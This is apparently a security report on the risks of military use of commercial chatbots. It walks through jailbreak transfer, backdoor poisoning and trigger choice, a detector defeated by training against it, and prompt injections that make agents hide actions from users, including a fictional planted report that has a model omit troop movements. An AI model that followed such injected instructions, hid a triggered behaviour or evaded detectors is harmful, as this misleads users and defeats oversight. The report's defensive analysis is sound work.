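More recently, GAO covertly tested all four main chatbots and published the results on 18 November 2026 in a report dated 16 October. In the spring of 2026, its investigators tested the consumer versions then on sale, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid.

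All four chatbots resisted by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, yet each gave the investigators usable information in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO consulted experts, visited sites and judged the attack plans largely viable. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions mistakes in the plans, such as misplaced roads and high walls that would have blocked the view of a target.

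One company and GAO reviewed more than 300 of the investigators' prompts. FedScoop reports that about a third had produced harmless answers and another third refusals, while in other cases the model had redirected the conversation to something safer. A tester who counted only refusals and redirections might have given that chatbot a good score, even though the investigators got the few successes they needed.

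Anthropic objected that the test had too few trials for statistical significance and that its results could not be used to compare the chatbots, and GAO agreed. The test still shows that a small team without inside access could get past each supplier's safeguards within a day or so. A foreign intelligence service would have more people and as much time as it liked.

All four companies say they have since improved their products. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes SpaceXAI's claim that it has improved "every layer of our technology stack". OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and generally got more refusals and safer answers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this. The replay also tested only the old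 requests, whereas a live investigator would change a request after each refusal.

GAO's finding also applies to classified networks, because military operators would rely on the same kind of training and filters to stop a model from disclosing or doing things it shouldn't. But the harm GAO tested for is not the main danger on these networks, where a bomb-disposal officer may have good reason to ask how a device works.

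### Practising on the public version

An attacker who practises on the public version relies on the attack also working on the military copy, which security researchers call transfer. Transfer has been a known problem since at least 2023, when researchers introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that uses a model's weights to search for jailbreaks, inputs that make a model ignore its safety training. Some of the jailbreaks GCG found on one model also worked on others.

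Later work has found that jailbreaks can transfer between models that have little in common. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a jailbreak made for a model with 70 billion weights that also worked on an unrelated one with 125 million. The paper explores whether defenders could exploit this by using a small model to help screen inputs for a large one. In 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes security warnings, described two general techniques that worked on services from seven suppliers, including all four discussed here, according to The Hacker News' *New Reports Uncover Jailbreaks, Unsafe Code, and Data Theft Risks* (2025).

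Attacks tend to transfer better between related models. In the Gray Swan contest, models from the same supplier often had the same weaknesses. A military copy is probably more closely related to the public version than any two of those models are to each other, since it may have the same weights or differ only by fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular use.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how well jailbreaks transfer from a model to its fine-tuned copies. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of five datasets, covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. Their new method attacked one copy at a time, without access to that copy or any feedback from it, using jailbreaks written with the original model and the other four copies. It succeeded on 63 to 89 per cent of attempts, depending on the original model. GCG, which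 used only the original model, succeeded on 9 to 40 per cent, and methods that didn't use the original model rarely exceeded 25 per cent. An attacker facing an air-gapped network would also have to work without feedback, but with the original model's weights he could fine-tune his own copies to practise on.

To achieve the high figures, an attacker needs the original model's weights, which the suppliers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok keep secret for their current leading models. The models in the study were also small. If an attacker can only type questions into the public version, the rate at which attacks transfer to a fine-tuned military copy may be well below 63 per cent. An attacker with stolen or leaked weights would not face that limit on access.

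Attackers may also be able to develop jailbreaks without the model's weights. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, trained their own model on another model's answers to harmless questions. Jailbreaks developed on this imitation then worked better on the original model.

Monitoring is one of the suppliers' better defences. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes months of attacks on the company's biological safeguards by the UK's AI Security Institute. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user. Monitoring makes practice on the public version slower and riskier, although a state can open many accounts. An attacker can weaken this defence by collecting harmless answers and practising privately on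 an imitation, which would set off far fewer alarms.

### What military fine-tuning changes

No known published study has measured how well attacks on a public model carry over to a version tuned for military work. The closest evidence is about refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models, compared its EdgeRunner 20B with gpt-oss-20b, the OpenAI model it started from. The original refused 97.0 per cent of the veterans' questions and the military version 96.7 per cent, so training on military material barely changed the refusal rate.

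If the habit survived, weaknesses in it may have survived too, but the study did not test that. This is still worrying because OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-20b, so an attacker who wanted to practise against EdgeRunner 20B would have the access that Tan and colleagues assumed.

The researchers then edited the weights to suppress refusals. The share of questions the model answered rose from 3.0 to 69.5 per cent, while its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 per cent. They want military models that never refuse a legitimate question, which is a sensible aim for a model used by a soldier in danger. But such an edit suppresses refusals for every user, whatever their purpose. If a supplier did the same to Grok or ChatGPT, a thief using a stolen login would no longer need a jailbreak for many requests.

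The edit could also make it more useful for attackers to practice on the public version. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks that beat well-defended models tended to work on weaker ones too. If the public version is the better defended of the two, an attack that succeeds there will probably also work on the edited version. However, the edit might not change the model's resistance to other attacks, such as instructions hidden in a document, so a reviewer would have to test for those separately.

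### What CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests commercial models for the government. In July 2025 its staff examined ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI had already had experts test it. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates had made 110 attempts to break it, mostly concerning biological misuse.

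According to OpenAI, CAISI found two flaws that those tests had missed. Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let an attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration but does not give the details.

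CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. Its team then combined these ordinary software faults with a way of hijacking the model itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A review that examined the software and the model separately could have approved both. OpenAI's own testers missed the flaws because they were mostly looking for a different kind of harm, not because they were careless. Months of testing before a military release could miss flaws for the same reason.

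### How long a repair takes

OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. It runs the public service itself, so one change protects every user. OpenAI took longer, up to two weeks, to patch a different fault in ChatGPT Agent that the security company Aurascape (2025) reported on 4 August 2025.

On an isolated network, the same repair takes more steps. The supplier must prepare a version for the military, someone must review it and carry it onto the network, and the operator must install it and check that everything still works. There are no public figures on how long this takes for a chatbot. The closest military comparison is old and concerns weapons. The Intercept (2018) reported GAO's finding that one weapons programme took months to apply patches due within three weeks, because each one needed so much testing.

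Skipping the tests would be risky, since new weights can bring new faults. The testing company SplxAI found OpenAI's GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse under the same system prompt, according to The Hacker News. Clean trials of an earlier version do not automatically count as evidence about the new one, so the number of clean trials, *n*, restarts at zero.

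The longer a flaw goes unrepaired, the more failures it can cause. If a flaw affects one query in 1,000 on a system that handles a million queries a day, it will cause 1,000 failures if the repair takes one day and 90,000 if it takes 90 days. An operator can shorten the wait by changing the system prompt, filtering out a known attack or switching off the affected tool. These measures may not require new model weights, but a filter that blocks one wording of an attack can miss another.

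A fix to the public version may help attackers target the isolated copy. OpenAI says it continuously searches for new attacks on agents already in use, which is good for its public customers. But an attacker who has saved a working input will notice when it stops working on the public service, and can guess that the isolated copy has not yet received the fix.

### One model, many commands

When many commands use the same model, an attacker has to find a flaw only once. A year of work to find a flaw might not be worthwhile if the target were one headquarters, but it would be if there were 40. Defenders save effort too, because one team can test the model for everyone and one fix can serve every command.

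Sharing a model also changes how failures are distributed across commands. Suppose ten commands each use a different model, and each model has a 5 per cent chance of an exploitable flaw coming to light in a given year. If the flaws are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one command is affected, but almost no chance that all ten are. If the ten share one model, the chance that any command is affected falls to 5 per cent, but the flaw could then affect all ten at once. Commanders can work around the loss of one assistant, but losing all ten during a crisis, or receiving misleading briefs from all ten, would be much harder to handle.

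Buying from several suppliers helps less than this calculation implies, because attacks that work on one supplier's model can also work on another's, so the models' flaws are not independent. But commands that use the same model weights won't necessarily see the same failures, since they may use different system prompts, documents and tools.

US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyberspace operations, is building systems that can swap one supplier's model for another, its chief AI officer told Sabin in *Future of Cybersecurity*. The command could then drop a faulty model without waiting for a repair, if it had already tested and approved a replacement without the same flaw.

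## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

The two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent were accidental. An adversary can also try to plant a flaw by poisoning a model's training data. The most worrying result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes its tests.

Against a classified network, the attack would take five steps:

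1. The adversary publishes text where anyone can post, such as on a website or in Wikipedia.
2. A supplier's crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects the text for training.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights to predict that text, which fixes an association between the trigger and a response.
4. The military carries the finished weights onto its network.
5. The trigger turns up in a document or a question, and the hidden behaviour starts.

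The air gap doesn't help, because this attacker needs no connection to the network after step 1. Checks on incoming files don't help much either. A checksum can confirm that the weights are the ones the supplier sent, but the supplier would have sent the poisoned weights without knowing it. A virus scanner looks for malicious code, but this kind of backdoor consists only of slightly different values for some of the weights.

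An adversary's best trigger is one that testers won't try but that is sure to come up in use. It might be the name of a warship the adversary has yet to launch, or a phrase in the adversary's own radio traffic, which an analyst may later ask the model to summarize. Testers can't try every input, so they are unlikely to find such a phrase by chance.

The adversary has to choose the trigger before the supplier trains the model, perhaps years before using it. But if the public version shares its weights with the military copy, the adversary can check whether the attack worked before any war starts by typing the trigger into the public chatbot.

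### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

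The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models got proportionally more clean data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made 24 combinations, and ran each combination three times, for 72 models in total.

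Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. This behaviour does little harm, and they chose it partly because they could measure it without further training.

The experiment measured the attack's effect by the rise in perplexity, which is high when a text's words are improbable in their context. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly garbled output. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 for every model size by the end of training, and the rise was smallest in the smallest models.

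The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. They made up about one token in 29,000 of the smallest models' training data (12 billion tokens) and about one in 619,000 of the largest models' (260 billion tokens). The poison worked at least as well in the largest models, even though it was almost 22 times more dilute.

Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, where they would make up one token in 24 million. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for more harmful behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant than gibberish.

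Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other behaviours. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger followed them. In that experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The models mostly behaved normally when the researchers used a phrase similar to the trigger, so a tester who guessed almost the right trigger would probably notice nothing.

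The fine-tuning result matters for military versions because fine-tuning uses much less data than the original training, and the data often comes from outside contractors, whom an adversary could try to recruit. Souly and colleagues also cite Wan and colleagues (2023), who used about 100 poisoned examples to make a language model treat chosen words or phrases as negative. A foreign intelligence service might find this more useful than making a model produce gibberish, since it could tilt an assessment of a person or a country without looking like a malfunction.

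The 250-document experiment left out the first and last stages of the attack. The researchers put their documents directly into the training data, so the documents did not have to be picked up by a crawler or get past a filter. A filter would probably catch pages of random tokens more easily than plausible prose. The researchers also did not give the models the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

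### The Pravda network

Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee that a supplier would use one poisoned page could make that page longer, so the discovery that 250 documents are enough to poison a model doesn't help attackers much. The logic is sound, though Anthropic has an interest in this question as a supplier.

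An attacker could poison training data through Wikipedia. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. This would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter models.

The best-known real attempt to influence chatbots is probably the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites with no connection to the newspaper Pravda. The Decoder reported that the network had about 150 domains and had published about 3.6 million articles, and that one of its sites drew fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own.

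The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suspected that so many articles with so few readers were really meant for software. Its researchers made this argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* and called the practice "LLM grooming", after the abbreviation for large language models. They wrote only of a "potential intent", which is appropriate because publishing in bulk can also be a way to push stories up search rankings.

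NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, then tested whether ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, would repeat 15 false stories from the network (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33 per cent of their answers. They identified the claims as disinformation in 48 per cent and gave no clear verdict in 18 per cent, according to The Decoder.

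In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed that grooming explains such results. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. According to an article by UTS (2025), an Australian university, only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked websites. Alyukov and colleagues attributed these cases to data voids, subjects with so little reliable material that a chatbot uses whatever it can find. They call their work a preliminary audit with a narrow focus.

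Both results could be right. NewsGuard chose stories that the network had spread, and reputable outlets may have written little about some of them. Voids also fill over time. The UTS article reports that when ChatGPT and Copilot were tested on two of NewsGuard's stories months later, they called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers. UTS describes the test as anecdotal.

Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the Pravda network was infiltrating "retrieved data", meaning pages that a chatbot looks up while answering. An air-gapped model on SIPRNet cannot search the public web, so it would repeat the network's false claims only if they had also got into its weights or into documents on SIPRNet. Wikipedia is again one possible route into the weights. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia's contributors had repeatedly cited the network's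 sites as sources. DFRLab, which investigates online disinformation, raised the question of how this affects models trained on Wikipedia but did not measure the effect.

The figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to propaganda of this kind. A made-up trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts a few hundred examples of it, but a false story about the war in Ukraine competes with thousands of accurate reports. An adversary would have a better chance with subjects that few others write about, such as a minor port or the range of a new radar. Intelligence analysts ask about such subjects more often than the general public does, so the data voids that Alyukov and colleagues describe may be a bigger problem for them.

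### Training data that looks harmless

Suppliers can filter out known propaganda sites, but a filter only helps if the harmful material is recognizable. *Subliminal Learning* (2025) describes a case in which it was not. Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, to display a trait such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model, the student, on those numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student sometimes picked up the trait, although the training data never mentioned it.

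The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and researchers also found it in smaller models from Alibaba and Google. This suggests that a supplier who trains a new model on another model's output may pass on traits that nobody can detect by reading it. To exploit this, an adversary would first have to control a model whose output the supplier uses.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is correct, training all of a model's weights should carry less risk. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation on the GPT models.

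### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Before release, suppliers train their models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. This training corrects only what the model does during training, so it does not correct a hidden behaviour whose trigger never appears in the training examples.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained backdoors into models to test whether standard safety training would remove them. According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, training on human ratings and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour to train it away. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

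Those researchers did not plant the backdoors through the original training data, as an outsider with a website would have to. Zhang and colleagues (2024) did use that route, and according to Souly and colleagues, the gibberish backdoors Zhang's team planted survived two common kinds of later training. But the models Zhang's team used had no more than 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones had trained on less text than is usual for their size.

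Later work has been somewhat more encouraging. When Souly and colleagues kept training their language-switching models on clean text, the backdoors slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions targeted latent adversarial training, which made it easier to remove backdoors from the tested models without knowing the trigger. The method disturbs a model's internal values during training instead of searching for bad inputs.

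A buyer still can't be sure that a backdoor is gone. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls complete removal an unsolved scientific problem. The report summarises TrojAI, a multi-year programme on hidden backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

### Finding a backdoor

TrojAI began in 2020 and concentrated on finished models, because buyers often cannot see how a supplier trained a model. Its teams developed two main approaches. Weight analysis checks a model's numerical weights for statistical oddities without running the model, which is fast but becomes less accurate as models grow. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, which takes far more computing power.

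The programme's most successful method for language models, BAIT, came from a team at Purdue University and searches for the hidden output instead of the trigger. If a backdoor makes a model answer with a particular sentence, poisoning has trained the model to predict, with near certainty, each word of that sentence from the one before. BAIT takes ordinary prompts, tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of the answer, and checks whether the model gives the words that follow unusually high probability.

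TrojAI scored detectors by the chance that they rate a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The detector BAIT scored 1.00 in TrojAI's own test and averaged 0.98 in its developers' larger test of 125 models, nearly all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Five older methods averaged 0.61. But BAIT relies on the backdoor having a fixed output. A backdoor that made a model leave warnings out of briefings would give BAIT no fixed sentence to find, because every briefing is different.

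Detectors also raised false alarms over what Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans, shortcuts that a model learned by itself. For example, an image model that has mostly seen cows on grass may take grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can use it like a backdoor without planting anything.

On 4 February 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced research on a scanner that detects backdoors in models whose weights are available. Models tend to memorize the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner has the model generate text and looks for recurring strings. It then ranks these strings by their effect on the model's output and its attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input the model uses. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised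 no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also recovered a working trigger from most of six models that had learned to write insecure code. The scanner does not repair the backdoors it detects (AI News, 2026).

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the same reasoning as for clean trials, the true rate could be as high as 21 per cent. The scanner's premise may also fail for triggers that are topics rather than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responded to people who sounded obsessed with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated was related to the backdoor. The researchers tested only this text-generation step, not the full scanner. Still, an adversary might well prefer a topic, such as a particular strait or missile,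 to an odd phrase that it would have to get into the model's input.

A newer method looks for triggers in a suspect model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built small models with a sycophancy backdoor: they agreed with a user's wrong answers whenever a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came before the question. Khilar subtracted the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one and measured how strongly the difference acted on each token in the vocabulary. Khilar then compared the scores with those of harmless fine-tuned models to filter out changes that any fine-tuning causes. For the example phrase, the top-ranked token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested.

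Khilar then tried to evade the method by adding a penalty for this trace to the poisoning process. This hid the trigger in every such model tested, and the backdoor still worked perfectly. An attacker who knows about the detector can therefore defeat it, at least in small models.

The method finds what fine-tuning has added to an original model that the tester trusts. A backdoor from poisoned web pages would already be in the original, so the subtraction would remove most signs of it. Comparing a military version with the public one could therefore reveal a trigger planted during government fine-tuning, but would probably miss one that both versions inherited.

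Another defence is to monitor the model while it runs. Researchers have trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal values of models with known backdoors to detect when the hidden behaviour is about to start. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites scores above 0.99 on the scale that TrojAI used, even for probes built without knowledge of the trigger. It cautions that probes may miss a backdoor trained to evade a known probe, or one in a different family of models.

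| Method | Models tested | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT (TrojAI) | 125, nearly all with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Average score of 0.98 | Running the model on many prompts |
| Microsoft's scanner | 54 with fixed-output backdoors or none, plus six that wrote insecure code; 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors found, no false alarms on 13 clean models | The weights and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens |
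| Khilar's weight comparison | 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models | 14 of 14, but none against an attacker who trained against the method | The weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions |
| Probes | Models with deliberately planted backdoors | Scores above 0.99 | The model's internal values while it runs |

Some backdoors may be impossible to find. Khilar cites mathematical proofs that someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor in certain simple networks so well that no practical test will detect it. That is a concern about insiders at the supplier. An outsider who can only publish text has much less control over the weights, so defenders have a better chance of finding the backdoor.

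### From laboratory models to military copies

In all these experiments, the researchers worked with models that they or their colleagues had poisoned. None was a deployed military model, and most were probably far smaller than the current versions of ChatGPT or Grok. Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI did not cover agents or models with more than about 7 billion parameters. The experiments therefore don't show whether any model on a classified network has a backdoor. The reported finding that Grok is unusually susceptible to data poisoning doesn't show this either, since a model can be easy to poison without anyone having done it.

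Without the suppliers' secret weights, outside researchers can't run most of these scans on the leading commercial models. The suppliers can, and the Pentagon could if it had access to the weights. The value of a clean scan depends on how many backdoors the scanner misses. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41, or 12 per cent. If a reviewer initially put the chance that a model contains a backdoor at 1 per cent, a clean scan with that miss rate would lower it to about 0.12 per cent. If the scanner missed 90 per cent of backdoors in much larger models, or of those that respond to a subject instead of a phrase, a clean scan would lower the chance only to about 0.9 per cent.

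## Hostile instructions in documents the model reads

An adversary without access to a model's training data can still influence the model through the documents it reads while in use. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, a web page or a report, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. This can work even on a model that has no backdoor.

### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

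In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained the problem by comparing it with an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A badly written website builds each query by pasting a visitor's words into an SQL command. If the visitor types SQL code instead of a name, the database may run it and reveal or change all its records.

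Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's words separately to fill the gap. The database never treats those words as a command.

The NCSC's David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that language models lack the separation between instructions and data that can prevent SQL injection. A model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in the computation limits which tokens can act as instructions. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it may get an interview.

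The usual remedies include training the model to put the operator's instructions first and screening outside text for attacks. David C regards these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. They reduce the risk, but he thinks there is a good chance that nothing will ever eliminate it the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection.

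He recommends treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged person tricks into using them for that person. A designer who accepts this will limit what a fooled model can do, and won't use a model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

### Why an intelligence network is exposed

Intelligence agencies collect intercepted mail, captured files and foreign websites because of who wrote them, so they can't keep out hostile instructions by accepting documents only from authors they trust.

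The Pentagon has not said which of these documents its chatbots read. But Claude summarized intelligence in Maven, and the Pentagon's AI office is urging the rest of the department to open its data to such tools, so some text written by adversaries has probably already reached a model. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) warned that when an analyst asks for a summary of events in the South China Sea, an adversary's influence operation may already have shaped the answer. The article was about biased training, but planted documents could have the same effect without the wait for a new model to be trained.

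David C passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between two programmers, which is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what its owner would let the stranger do. On an intelligence network, the text may come from a foreign general staff. Under a strict reading of the rule, the assistant could not read a secret report alongside a captured file, although analysts want it in large part to make such comparisons.

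### A planted report

In a fictional example, a country plans to move its 14th Brigade to a neighbour's border without the United States noticing. Its intelligence service writes a supply report about the brigade, nearly all of it true, and leaves the report on a laptop it expects American forces to capture. American forces capture the laptop, and someone copies its files into a secret database that already holds two million documents.

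A few days later, an analyst asks a chatbot what the brigade has been doing that week. The retrieval software represents every passage in the database as a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects. It converts the question the same way and selects the ten closest passages. The planted report is full of the brigade's name, the right dates and the terms an analyst would use, so it ranks near the top. Another of the ten passages comes from a satellite report that the brigade's vehicles left their depot on Tuesday night.

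The planted report also contains an instruction for software to omit vehicle movements from any summary, and the model follows it. Its summary covers fuel, leave and repairs, and every statement in it is true. The analyst asked for a summary to avoid reading ten documents, and has no reason to open the satellite report.

The planted report could also contain no instruction and just state that the brigade is sending its vehicles away for repair. Armies have long planted lies like this, and an experienced analyst would treat the statement as an enemy's claim. But a model may combine it with the satellite report and write that the vehicles left for repair, so the analyst can't see that the repair explanation came from the enemy.

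To work, planted text must be among the passages the system selects for the model, and it must then change the model's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attack that added five texts per targeted question to a database of millions and produced the attacker's chosen answer 90 per cent of the time. The attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) needed only one text per question.

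The models in those experiments are now old, and the attackers chose the exact questions beforehand. An enemy can't know what an analyst will type, but can guess the subject and plant several reports on it. If defenders can identify the planted reports, they can end the attack by deleting them from the database, which wouldn't work for a model already trained on poisoned data.

### Distortion instead of theft

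The best-documented attack of this kind on a commercial product was designed to steal data. It exploited EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search its user's emails and files. Aim Security discovered the flaw, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions disguised as ordinary business text. When the employee later asks Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files, follows the instructions and writes the secret into a web link. The employee's software opens the link automatically, which sends the secret to the attacker.

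Aim's researchers found a way around Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, its rule that removed outside links and its block on unapproved websites. They reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email made ChatGPT's research agent send data from the user's inbox to an attacker. The data was sent from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the victim's own computers might not have recorded it.

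On SIPRNet, the last step of EchoLeak would fail because the link could not reach a server on the internet. The earlier steps could still work. Hostile text would arrive by a normal route, the model would read it while answering an unrelated question, and the answer would conceal the source of the instructions. An adversary could therefore influence the answer even without extracting a secret. Microsoft and the database both rated the severity of an information leak, so their ratings don't measure this harm.

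Such attacks are hard to control, though whoever wrote the supply report may get a hint of its effect from later events, such as whether American reconnaissance flights near the border increase. Defenders also have little evidence, because when a summary omits one fact, the logs contain only a normal-looking answer.

### How often injections succeed

In the 2025 Gray Swan contest, 27.1 per cent of attacks hidden in outside material succeeded, compared with 5.7 per cent of attacks typed directly to the model, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Gray Swan has since run a second public contest on hidden instructions only.

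*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid it from the user in its final answer. In one scenario, an office version of the troop example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

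About 3 per cent of attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results and Opus in 13 of them. Successes against each model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, so the participants had not run out of attacks that worked.

When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model, Grok 4 and OpenAI's models were the most resistant after the Claude family. The General Services Administration found that biased data easily corrupts Grok. The two findings are compatible because a model can ignore instructions from an untrusted source and still treat that source's claims as true.

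The replay also confirmed that attacks that beat well-defended models tend to work on weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same pattern. An adversary who doesn't know which supplier's model a headquarters uses can develop attacks on the best-defended public model and expect many of them to work on the others.

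Because contestants saw the conversation leading up to their attack and knew exactly what they had to make the model do, Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn with the model. An outsider attacking a classified network would have neither advantage, but could make many attempts by planting many documents. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a separate Gray Swan test using very strong attacks, which beat that model 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred.

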